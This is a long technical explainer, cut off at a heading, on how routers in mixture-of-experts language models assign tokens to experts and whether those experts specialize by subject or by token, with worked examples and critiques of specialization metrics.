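# Whether experts in sparsely gated mixture-of-experts language models specialize by domain or by token

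## How a sparsely gated mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small networks side by side, called experts, and run only a few of them on any given piece of text. Engineers can therefore enlarge the model without a matching rise in the computation needed for each word. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a small open model with 6.9 billion parameters that uses 1.3 billion of them at a time. The model card *Kimi K3* lists a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active.

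The word "expert" suggests that one of these networks handles law and another chemistry. Whether trained models divide their work this way is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires some technical terms.

### The layer that experts replace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a numeric ID, which the model first uses to look up a learned vector. This vector is a list of numbers that the model's layers then modify.

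Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same layout. A block has two parts. Self-attention gathers information for each token from the other tokens in its context. The feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each token's vector alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. With normalization steps left out, as in the account by Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, a block turns an incoming vector x into an outgoing vector x′ like this:

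h = x + Attention(x)

x′ = h + FFN(h)

Both lines add the new result to what was there before. Each token therefore has a running total that every part of every block reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of the residual stream to describe this running total in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector h that reaches the FFN is the token's hidden state at that layer. It contains traces of both the token ID and whatever attention has brought in from the context, so a mechanism that sorts tokens by their hidden states could end up sorting them by either.

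### From hidden state to output

An MoE layer replaces the block's single FFN with E separate FFNs, called experts, and adds a router, a small learned matrix P with one row per expert. The layer then processes each hidden state in four steps.

1. It computes a score, or logit, for every expert: g = Ph. The logit gᵢ is the dot product of h with row i of P, so it is large when h points in the direction of that row.
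2. It turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function: pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ).
3. It keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest. This is top-k routing.
4. It runs the selected experts on h and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its probability: y = Σ pᵢ FFNᵢ(h), where the sum covers only the selected experts. The result y joins the residual stream as the output of an ordinary FFN would.

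In this example, a layer has four experts, k = 2, and a hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, 1). Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Expert | Row of P | Logit | Softmax probability | Weight if rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.032 | does not run |
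| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | does not run |

Experts 1 and 2 run. Suppose they output (1, −2) and (3, 1). The layer's output is then 0.644 × (1, −2) + 0.237 × (3, 1), or about (1.35, −1.05), and the token leaves the block as (3.35, −0.05). The two weights sum to only 0.881 because the softmax assigned the remaining probability to experts that did not run. Many models therefore rescale the selected weights to sum to one, which here changes the layer's output to (1.54, −1.19). ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, call both variants common. They point out that without rescaling, a token whose probabilities are spread over many experts gets a small output only because most of the probability fell on experts outside the top k.

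If the same token occurs in another sentence, attention may change its hidden state to (−1, 2). The logits then become −1, 2, 3 and −2.5, so experts 3 and 2 run instead. The router's only input is h, so the token ID or a label such as "legal text" can affect the selection only through h. Each MoE layer selects experts separately, so a model with 16 such layers routes each token 16 times.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together by gradient descent on the model's prediction error. Selecting experts by rank provides no useful gradient, but the router still learns because its probabilities multiply the experts' outputs. If a larger share for expert 1 would have improved the prediction, the gradient raises expert 1's logit for similar hidden states. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which brought sparse layers of this kind to language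 modeling, relied on k being larger than 1 to train the router this way. Its router applied the softmax after discarding the low scores, so with k = 1 the remaining weight would always equal 1 and the router could not learn from it. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) took the softmax over all experts before selecting one, and found that k = 1 then works well.

### Collapse and the balancing loss

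An expert receives no gradient from a token it does not process, which makes the plain version of the layer unstable. Early in training, one expert scores slightly higher than the rest by chance, so it processes more tokens and improves faster. Training then raises its router score further, while the idle experts do not improve.

Shazeer and colleagues measured this imbalance in a model with 256 experts, four of them active per word. Without a penalty on imbalance, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, and the model's test perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 39.8. Adding penalties reduced the busiest expert's load to between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average, and perplexity to about 35.6. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the experiment in a transformer and got similar results. Without a penalty, the first MoE layer initially sent every token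 to a single expert. A second expert later took some of the tokens, and the others remained "dead weights", as the researchers call them.

The penalty in general use is the one that Fedus and colleagues simplified from earlier versions. For each batch of training text, let fᵢ be the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and let p̄ᵢ be the average probability that the router assigned to expert i over all tokens in the batch. The load-balancing loss is

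L = α · E · Σ fᵢ p̄ᵢ

where the sum runs over all E experts and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts in perfect balance, every fᵢ and p̄ᵢ is 1/4, the sum is 1/4, and multiplication by E gives 1. If one expert takes 70 percent of tokens and probability and the others 10 percent each, the same calculation gives 2.08. If one expert takes everything, it gives 4. The factor E is there to keep the balanced value at 1 however many experts a layer has. Since fᵢ is a count, it has no gradient, and the training signal passes through p̄ᵢ: the loss pushes down each expert's average probability in proportion to the traffic that the expert already has. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main objective. They also capped the number of tokens an expert could take from one batch. A token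 over the cap skipped the layer, and its vector travelled on unchanged along the residual stream.

Any division of the tokens into equal shares satisfies the balancing loss. With four experts, one could receive a quarter of the vocabulary, a quarter of the topics or a random quarter of everything, and L would be 1 in each case. The loss forces the experts to divide the work, and the rest of training determines how they divide it. However, Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the pressure toward equal use may itself keep experts from specializing in domains, which are broad kinds of text such as law or code.

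### Small experts and shared experts

Early MoE transformers had a modest number of large experts and sent each token to one or two of them. Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek argued that this design limits specialization in two ways. With only 8 or 16 experts, each has to learn very different kinds of knowledge. And because all kinds of tokens need some of the same basic knowledge, several experts will learn it separately.

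To reduce the crowding, Dai and colleagues split every expert into m smaller ones and activate m times as many, which keeps the parameter count and computation the same but allows many more combinations of experts. A layer that selects 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations, while splitting each expert into four and selecting 8 of 64 gives 4,426,165,368. To reduce the duplication, they also set aside a few shared experts that process every token regardless of the router's scores, so that these can hold common knowledge and the routed experts need not each store it.

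Fine-grained experts have become standard. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 routed experts per layer in DeepSeek-V3, 128 in Qwen3 and 384 in Kimi K2, and the newer Kimi K3 selects 16 from 896. Support for shared experts is more mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that selects 4 of 32 routed experts with one that selects 3 of 31 and always runs one shared expert. The layer with the shared expert performed slightly worse, which they attribute to the drop in possible expert combinations from 35,960 to 4,495. Their tests favoured small experts, though the gains diminished. Going from 8 experts to 32 smaller ones improved two standard benchmarks by around 10 percent, and going to 64 added one or two percent. A survey of the field, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), lists the shared expert as an optional part of the usual 2026 design,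 which also includes top-k routing, fine-grained experts, and load balancing either over large batches or by a method that needs no extra loss.

In a layer that runs 16 experts at once, the experts process each token together, so anyone who examines a single expert may find that its contribution makes little sense on its own.

### Where the expectation of specialists came from

The idea is much older than the transformer. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues addressed the interference that arises when one network is trained on several subtasks and what it learns for one disrupts what it has learned for another. They argued that if the training cases fall naturally into subsets, separate expert networks and a gating network that assigns cases to them should reduce this interference, because an error on one case then changes only the weights of the experts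 responsible for it.

Their test was a vowel recognition task with recordings from 75 speakers. The four vowels formed two pairs, and the vowels within each pair were hard to tell apart. Different experts came to concentrate on different pairs. The mixtures reached the same accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size in about half as many passes through the data. Without a balancing loss, they ended up using only two or three of their four or eight experts in every simulation, about as many as the task had parts.

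Jacobs and colleagues objected in 1991 to earlier systems that compared the desired output with a blend of all the experts' outputs. Under that rule, they argued, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, so a change in one expert alters the task of all the rest. They instead compared each expert's output with the target separately, so that experts compete for cases. Modern layers return to blending when k is above 1, because they add the outputs of several experts. The sum then joins a residual stream that also carries contributions from other layers, and training scores only the final prediction. Sparse selection limits how many experts in a layer are coupled on any one token, but the reasons Jacobs and colleagues gave for expecting clean specialists apply only in part to current language models.

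Shazeer and colleagues revived both the architecture and the expectation that experts would specialize. They reported that experts "become highly specialized" by syntax, semantics or both, and illustrated this with three of the 2,048 experts in an English-to-French translation model, listing the inputs that drew each expert's largest weights in one training batch. The first expert's list includes "researchers", "innovation" and "technology". The second consists almost entirely of the article "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical". The third includes "rapidly", "swiftly", "quick" and "fastest". This is thin evidence because it covers only three experts and shows only the top of each list. It is also ambiguous, since the first list could reflect a topic or just a family of words, the second looks like grammar, and the third looks like word meaning.

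The stronger expectation, that experts specialize by subject, has persisted. In their 2025 survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Song and colleagues write that each expert "can specialize in a certain domain, linguistic pattern, or modality". ElKady and colleagues caution that no expert starts out as "the code expert", because any role an expert has develops during training.

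### What "specialized" can mean

Disputes over whether experts specialize often run together claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is architectural modularity, which means that the network has separate parts. This is true of an MoE model by construction, since every expert has its own weights. But the experts are less separate than this suggests, because all experts in a layer read the same hidden state and write to the same residual stream. Since each expert is an FFN with one layer of hidden units, together they are equivalent to one very wide FFN whose units switch on in blocks. In a comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, the MoE model had 64 blocks of 1,024 units and switched on 8 blocks per token, so it used 8,192 units, the same number as the dense model. Engineers chose the block size, and a natural unit of knowledge may not fit one block.

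Routing specialization means that experts receive different inputs, which anyone with access to the router can check by counting which tokens go to each expert. Experts that receive different inputs may still compute the same function. If expert 1 received all the law tokens and expert 2 all the chemistry tokens, but their weights were identical, the routing would be fully specialized and swapping the two experts would change nothing. Some MoE models do start training with identical experts because engineers build them by upcycling, which means copying the FFN of a trained dense model once for each expert.

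Functional decomposability is a much stronger property, in which the parts have separate functions, so changing one part changes one ability and leaves the others intact. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that complex systems made of nearly independent modules can adapt quickly because a change in one need not disturb the rest. Counting tokens cannot establish functional decomposability. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use the neuroscience standard of double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. In practice, selectivity, meaning that a part responds mostly to one kind of input, serves as a proxy for that test, but it can mislead.

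Dividing a network into separate modules does not guarantee that the modules will specialize in different functions. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) connected two recurrent networks of 100 neurons and gave each one a handwritten digit. The pair had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise, which required passing only one bit between the networks. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the networks and used three measures of how far each had specialized in its own digit. There was little or no specialization at a structural modularity of 0.35, where the maximum is 0.5. By two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were in place. Their later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource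 constraints* (2025), confirmed in several variants of the setup that structural modularity does not generally guarantee specialization. These are toy networks, and it is hard to say where an MoE model would fall on their scale, because experts in the same layer have no direct connections but their outputs are available to every expert in the layers above.

Understanding or editing a network part by part requires functional decomposability. If an expert holds the model's knowledge of chemistry and little else, a researcher can study that ability by studying one small network, and an engineer can remove it by deleting the expert. If the expert merely receives most of the chemistry tokens, deleting it may leave the ability largely in place, because other experts duplicate the knowledge, or may damage grammar and arithmetic too. An intermediate possibility is that the model's functions are separable,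 but not by expert. Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in some recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. Switching off chosen sets of neurons produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00 on their index), while switching off chosen directions in the space of neuron activity produced a clear one (0.47). The functions of an MoE model could likewise be separable but each spread over several experts, in which case a list of what each expert does would be a poor guide to the network.

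## How specialization is measured, and how vocabulary can pass for topic

Measures of routing specialization all start from counts of the tokens each expert receives from several kinds of text. They differ in what they compare these counts with, and the same router can appear to route by domain on one measure and by word on another.

### Shares and ratios

Muennighoff and colleagues define an expert's domain specialization as the fraction of a domain's tokens that it processes:

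share of domain D = N(i, D) / N(D)

Here N(D) is the number of tokens from domain D, and N(i, D) is the number of those tokens for which the router selects expert i as one of its k experts. If the router spread tokens uniformly, every expert's share would be k/E. That share is 8/64, or 12.5 percent, in OLMoE, and 2/8, or 25 percent, in Mixtral-8x7B, an earlier model with eight large experts per layer.

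A share far from k/E shows that the router uses the expert unevenly, but not that the expert prefers the domain, because an expert that receives 30 percent of the code tokens may also receive 30 percent of the tokens in every other domain. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues therefore subtract the expert's average share in the other domains from its share in the domain of interest.

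Another way to correct for a busy expert is to divide. The ratio

p(domain given expert) / p(domain)

compares the domain's part in the expert's own workload with its part in the whole corpus. By Bayes' rule it equals p(expert given domain) / p(expert), so a value of 1 means that the expert runs as often on this domain as on text in general. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, compared routing with the make-up of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and describe it as close to proportional.

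Muennighoff and colleagues measure specialization on single words with vocabulary specialization, N(i, x) / N(x), the fraction of all occurrences of token ID x that go to expert i. They compute it for the token the model is processing and for the next token, either the true one or the model's prediction. Rare tokens easily reach extreme values, since a token that occurs twice can go to the same expert both times by chance. Their list of examples therefore leaves out token IDs that appear fewer than ten times.

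A high value does not prove that the router responds to the word itself. In layer 7 of OLMoE, one expert is the router's first choice for 80 percent of the occurrences of "Quran". That would happen whether the router responded to the token ID or to religious text, because the word seldom occurs anywhere else.

### A domain pattern without any use of context

The reverse error, mistaking a preference for certain tokens for a preference for a domain, is easier to make. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that their two measures are closely linked, because each domain has its own distribution of words. Another expert in layer 7 is active on both scientific papers and code, and the tokens it specializes in include "sq", "YR" and "GHz". Measurements are common in both kinds of text and rare in books, so a preference for measurement tokens is enough to make the expert look specialized in science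 and code.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose every token is either a symbol or a word. Symbols make up 40 percent of the tokens in code and 10 percent in prose, and expert 1 receives 90 percent of symbols and 10 percent of words wherever they occur.

| | Part of code | Part of prose | Fraction that goes to expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Words | 60% | 90% | 10% |

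The expert receives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 percent of code tokens and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of prose tokens. Plotted by domain, these shares would make it look like a code expert, even though the router ignores context and would route a bracket the same way in a novel as in a program.

The ratio has the same problem, and it also depends on the mix of text in the corpus. If the sample is half code and half prose, expert 1 runs on 30 percent of all tokens, so its ratio for code is 42/30 = 1.4, and code makes up 70 percent of the tokens it processes. If only a tenth of the sample is code, the expert runs on 20.4 percent of all tokens and the ratio rises to about 2.1, but code makes up only 21 percent of the tokens it processes. The router is the same in both samples, so an expert can be twice as likely to run on code as on text in general even when most of the tokens it processes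 are prose.

### Splitting a difference into vocabulary and context

With the right counts, the two influences can be separated exactly. For a domain D, let q_D(x) be the fraction of its tokens that have ID x, and let r_D(x) be the fraction of those occurrences that go to the expert. The expert's share of the domain is then Σ q_D(x) r_D(x), where the sum runs over the vocabulary. For two domains A and B, the difference between the shares is

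Σ (q_A − q_B) × (r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ (r_A − r_B) × (q_A + q_B)/2

The first sum is the vocabulary part. It measures the effect of differences in word frequency between the domains, with the rate at which the router sends each word to the expert fixed at its average over the two domains. The second sum is the context part. It measures the effect of differences in that rate for the same word, with the word's frequency fixed at its average. Multiplying out the brackets leaves Σ q_A r_A − Σ q_B r_B, so the two parts add up to the full difference. Demographers use the same identity to split a difference in death rates between two countries into a part due to age structure and a part due to the death rates at each age.

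In the example above, r is the same in code and prose, so the context part is zero and all 24 points come from vocabulary. Now suppose that expert 1 takes 30 percent of the words in code and nothing else changes. Its share of code rises to 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, or 54 percent, which is 36 points above its share of prose.

| | Vocabulary part | Context part |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | (0.4 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.27 | (0.9 − 0.9) × 0.25 = 0 |
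| Words | (0.6 − 0.9) × 0.2 = −0.06 | (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.15 |

So 21 of the 36 points come from vocabulary and 15 from context. The vocabulary figure is an average over the two domains. It would be 24 points based only on the router's treatment of words in prose, and 18 based only on its treatment of words in code. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice between them.

The result still depends on how finely the analyst divides the vocabulary. Suppose that a quarter of the words in code are programming keywords such as "elif", which rarely occur in prose, and that expert 1 takes 90 percent of these keywords and 10 percent of all other words, regardless of context. It then takes 30 percent of the words in code, as in the second case, but the router has again used only token IDs. The table showed 15 points of "context" only because it grouped all words together. The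 analyst should therefore split the data by individual token ID. Even then, if a token occurs in only one domain, the analyst can't know how the router would treat it in the other.

If a context part remains after this refinement, the router is responding to something besides the current token, but not necessarily to the topic. The previous word, the position in the sentence and the grammatical role also differ between code and prose, and all reach the hidden state through attention. Zhou and colleagues ran a related check on token types that all their domains share, and most of the gap between domains remained.

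### Overlap between sets of experts

Some studies first reduce each domain to a list of its most used experts and then compare the lists. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) builds such lists for languages, taking the K experts with the highest routing frequency in each layer. The usual way to compare two sets A and B is their Jaccard overlap, the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to either:

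J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Zhou and colleagues instead divide the number of shared members by the size of one set, and they apply this measure to sets of neurons inside the experts. For sets of equal size, their overlap o converts to Jaccard as J = o / (2 − o). Two lists of eight experts with four in common have o = 0.5 and J = 4/12, or about 0.33, so the same lists can look more or less similar depending on the formula.

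Either number should be compared with the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between two samples of the same kind of text. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts share one expert on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.07. To measure overlap within the same kind of text, Zhou and colleagues gathered 128 documents for each group of texts and split them into halves. When they selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each half, two halves of the same group shared only 58 to 74 percent of them. An overlap of 60 percent between two domains would therefore not by itself show that they differ.

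Overlap is easy to understand, but the cutoff discards information. An expert that receives 13.1 percent of a domain's tokens may be listed while one that receives 13.0 percent is not, so domains with nearly identical routing can have quite different lists. The vocabulary confound also remains, because the lists are built from the same routing shares as before.

### Divergence from the layer average

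Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, avoid domain labels altogether. They group the vocabulary into clusters by the similarity of the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token. For each expert they compute P, the distribution of its tokens over the clusters, and compare it with Q, the average distribution over all experts in the layer. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

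JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The score is 0 when the distribution of the expert's tokens across clusters matches the layer average and 1 when the two distributions have no cluster in common. In the first symbols-and-words example, with equal amounts of code and prose, three quarters of the tokens that reach expert 1 are symbols, compared with a layer average of one quarter, so its score is 0.19.

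Chance alone can produce a positive score. An expert that received 100 tokens cannot cover 5,000 clusters, so its distribution will differ from the average even if the router assigned those tokens at random. Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from Q and subtract its expected score.

The score has two versions. The routing version uses the tokens that the router sends to the expert. The functional version uses the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely. The logit lens identifies these tokens by multiplying the expert's output vector by the model's output matrix. The functional version is less reliable in early layers, where internal vectors don't yet correspond closely to vocabulary items.

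Both versions assign each token ID to one cluster, whatever the surrounding text. A cluster of economic terms is therefore a list of words, and a high routing score shows that an expert prefers certain vocabulary but cannot show that it responds to economic text. The routing version can also miss an expert with a narrow subject. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in layer 14 of OLMoE that promotes terms from role-playing games, although the tokens it receives are mostly connectives such as "and", "of" and "into". With 5,000 clusters, its routing score is only 0.10, while its functional score is 0.42.

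### The five DBES metrics

*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines a set of test questions with five metrics of its own. The questions come from nine dataset partitions in seven domains, including competition mathematics, medical exams, legal tasks and two kinds of programming. As the model answers each question, the software logs the experts selected for every generated token. For each domain, this produces a table with one row per layer and one column per expert, converted to proportions so that each row sums to 1.

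| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Routing specialization | Σ p log(E p) over the experts in a layer, averaged over layers, where p is an expert's proportion of the row |
| Normalized effective rank | (Σσ)² / Σσ², divided by the smaller of the numbers of layers and experts, where the σ are the singular values of the table |
| Domain isolation | 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the domain's table and those of the other domains |
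| Routing stiffness score | Average alignment between the router's probabilities and random plus and minus signs |
| N-gram expertise | Fraction of windows of n consecutive tokens in which at least one expert runs on every token |

Only domain isolation compares one domain with another. Routing specialization measures how unevenly a model uses its experts within a single domain, so a model that favoured the same few experts everywhere would score high. Its maximum is log(E/k), which is larger for models with sparser routing. Wang and colleagues rescale the counts to remove the effect of E and k, but turning each row into proportions cancels the rescaling. The main results for Qwen3-235B range from 0.49 to 0.99 across domains, but a later robustness check lists 2.34, and the difference is unexplained.

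Domain isolation is the measure closest to the question of whether experts divide text by subject, but vocabulary affects it too. In a layer with two experts and k = 1, the context-blind router from the first example splits code between them in the proportions 0.42 and 0.58, and prose in the proportions 0.18 and 0.82. The cosine similarity is 0.92 and the isolation is 0.08, whereas a router that made no distinction between code and prose would score 0. The choice of partitions also affects the score. Two of the nine are the development and test sets of the same medical exam collection. They are near-duplicates but count as separate domains, which lowers the isolation of medicine.

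The effective rank is meant to capture the variety of expert combinations that a domain requires, but it depends on how the experts are numbered. For example, if a model has two layers of two experts each and always uses expert 1 in both layers, its table has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and the normalized rank is 0.5. Swapping the expert labels in the second layer leaves the model unchanged, but the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the normalized rank becomes 1. Since the numbering in real models is arbitrary, a difference in effective rank is hard to interpret.

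The stiffness score has a more basic flaw. Wang and colleagues adapted it from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best member of a family of functions can fit random noise. They apply the formula to one fixed router, but random signs have an average alignment of zero with any fixed set of numbers, so the score should average zero for any router. The reported scores for Qwen3-30B are consistent with this, at about 0.00004 with 500 samples, 0.00002 with 1,000 and 0.00001 with 2,000. The score halves each time the number of samples doubles, which means that it is approaching zero and its size depends on the number of samples, although Wang and colleagues call this convergence. They concede elsewhere that the metric is only a weak indication of expertise.

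N-gram expertise, unlike the other measures, takes the order of the tokens into account. The topic of a passage rarely changes from one word to the next but the token ID nearly always does, so a router that followed only topic would keep selecting the same experts, while one that followed token IDs would keep switching. For windows of ten tokens, Wang and colleagues report scores between about 0.1 and 1.7 percent, well above what they calculate for independent choices but far below what steady routing by topic would produce. A second version of the metric measures whether the same group of related experts stays active. Neither version separates topic from other causes of persistence, and an expert that ran on every token would get a perfect score.

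### Choices that change the result

Counting every token gives most of the weight to common words and punctuation. If all prompts end with the same token and a study counts only that token, any difference in routing must come from context rather than vocabulary, but the result applies only to that token in that role. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues counted only proper nouns and technical terms in Qwen3-235B, which raised the five-token persistence score from 2.89 to 3.47 percent. Results also depend on whether a study counts all selected experts or only the highest-ranked one. In OLMoE, uniform routing would give each expert 12.5 percent of tokens if all eight selected experts are counted, but 1.6 percent if only the top one is.

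Routing can be measured on text that models are given or on text that they generate. When every model reads the same documents, differences in routing cannot come from differences in the text, though models may split it into different tokens. DBES instead logs generated tokens, up to 1,024 per answer. Two models may answer the same legal question in different words and at different lengths, so a gap between their scores could come from their writing as well as from their routers. The advantage of generated text is that it shows which experts a model uses when it does the task.

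Researchers can define domains by dataset labels or by clusters taken from the model. A dataset label usually combines a subject with a format. For example, papers from a physics archive contain formulas in a markup language, and exam questions come with lettered options. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of format by comparing multiple-choice and free-form text from the same content or language category. The sets of important neurons overlapped by 35 percent on average across the two formats, compared with 67 percent between samples of multiple-choice text and 61 percent between samples of free-form text. Much of the apparent difference between domains in a benchmark could therefore be a difference in task format. Clusters taken from the model don't depend on human labels, but those of Herbst and colleagues are clusters of words, so they have the limits described above.

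Measuring specialization by broad domain can miss experts that specialize in narrow topics. Suppose that an expert in OLMoE processed every token from one eighth of the narrow topics within each broad domain, and no other tokens. It would be highly specialized, but its share of every broad domain would be 12.5 percent, the same as under uniform routing. Lasy and colleagues argue that real experts resemble this case. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several, and they propose that these are often unrelated. For example, they describe one expert that responds to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

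Finer categories also tend to raise a divergence score. Splitting a category in two can never reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions, and it increases the divergence whenever the expert's preferences differ between the halves. An expert in OLMoE's layer 15 that closes brackets in mathematical markup has a functional score of 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. Herbst and colleagues interpret such a rise as evidence that late experts perform narrow tasks, which is plausible for this one. But almost any expert departs from the average somewhere within a broad category, so a rise alone does not show how narrow an expert's role is.

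Lasy and colleagues instead measured breadth with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. A person can describe many of these features in words. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and counted how many of about 50 clusters of meaning these fell into. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Random assignment would give about 16.6, and they expect a count of 1 if each expert has a single coherent domain. That is too strict for broad domains, since a subject like medicine could easily span several clusters. The counts do rule out experts with one narrow topic, but they are compatible with experts whose features are loosely related.

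## Evidence that routing follows token identity and syntax

The view that routers sort text by word or word class rather than by subject rests mainly on four studies from 2022 to 2024. These studies are now dated, because none of their models had more than 64 experts per layer and the largest current models have hundreds. Several studies from 2026 reproduce parts of the result, mostly on small or older models.

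The view combines two claims, that a given token ID goes to the same experts wherever it occurs and that different tokens with the same grammatical role go to the same experts. "Light" has one token ID but can be a noun, a verb or an adjective, while "for" and the French "pour" have different IDs and the same role. Most of the studies did not separate the two claims.

### ST-MoE (2022)

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, studied a model with an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. Most current language models have only a decoder. The encoder and decoder each had six MoE layers with 32 experts. During training, the decoder had to supply stretches of text that had been cut from the input, each replaced with a numbered marker called a sentinel token. After training, the researchers passed a batch of text through the model and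 looked at which tokens each expert received.

In every encoder layer, at least one expert specialized in sentinel tokens. Other encoder experts received mostly punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs (such as "died", "falling" and "identified"), numbers, or proper names (such as "Kent", "Colin" and "Sam"). Another expert received words for colour and position, such as "dark", "upper" and "blue", which are related in meaning but do not share a single word class. Zoph and colleagues write that they selected these examples and that many other experts had no clear specialization. They do not report how many of the 192 encoder experts fit any category.

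Zoph and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely the router spread the sentinel tokens across experts. Entropy is 0 if one expert receives them all and about 3.5 if 32 experts share them equally. In the encoder, it fell from 2.2 in the first MoE layer to 1.2 in the last, equivalent to about nine and three equally used experts. In the decoder, it was 3.4 in all six layers, equivalent to about 30 experts. The researchers also found no decoder experts with a recognizable syntactic or semantic role.

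They suspect that the training task caused this difference. The balancing loss was applied to groups of 456 tokens in the decoder, against 2,048 in the encoder, and sentinels made up a larger part of the decoder's text. An expert that took all the sentinels would have exceeded its balanced share. The result is therefore weak evidence about decoder-only models trained on ordinary text, several of which do have experts with clear token preferences.

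A multilingual version of the model provides better evidence that routing follows syntax. One encoder expert received both "for" and the French "pour", and another received articles and similar words in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. Token IDs cannot explain these groupings, because the words are different tokens. Zoph and colleagues found no expert that specialized in a language.

### Mixtral (January 2024)

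Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts that specialize in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They ran Mixtral-8x7B, which has 32 layers and selects two of eight experts in each, on several parts of the Pile. They then plotted each expert's share of the tokens at the first, a middle and the last layer (layers 0, 15 and 31). The shares were very similar for physics and mathematics papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers from PhilPapers. Only DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated exercises, differed slightly, mainly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to its artificial text and narrow range of language.

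These plots are evidence against experts dividing the work by subject, but they do not show that experts divide it by word. Papers full of mathematical markup use different tokens from philosophy papers, so a router with strong token preferences would normally send them to the experts in somewhat different proportions. The proportions could still be similar if each of the eight large experts handled such a varied set of tokens that the differences cancelled. Eight experts are also too few for narrow subjects to have one each. Jiang and colleagues compared the plots by eye, without measuring how much two samples from the same source differ.

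As evidence that routing follows syntax, "Mixtral of Experts" presents sample passages of Python, mathematics and English with each token coloured by its first-choice expert. The tokens that make up "self" in Python often went to the same expert, as did those that make up "Question" in English. Indentation tokens in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. The passages are too short to show how common these patterns are.

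Jiang and colleagues also counted how often two consecutive tokens shared an expert. The ranges below cover eight parts of the Pile.

| | Same first-choice expert | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.5% | 46% |
| Layer 0 | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Layer 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Layer 31 | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

Mixtral's figures fit routing by token ID much better in the first layer than in the middle. Consecutive tokens rarely have the same ID, so a router that used only token IDs should repeat its choice of expert at close to the chance rate, as Mixtral's does at layer 0. The chance rate assumes that all experts are equally busy. If one expert were the first choice for a quarter of all tokens and the other seven shared the rest equally, independent choices would repeat 14.3 percent of the time, which is enough to explain layer 0. To reach the middle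 layer's 28 percent in the same way, one expert would have to be the first choice for about half of all tokens. The middle layer is therefore more likely to respond to something that neighbouring tokens have in common, such as the phrase or the topic.

### OpenMoE and "context-independent specialization" (2024)

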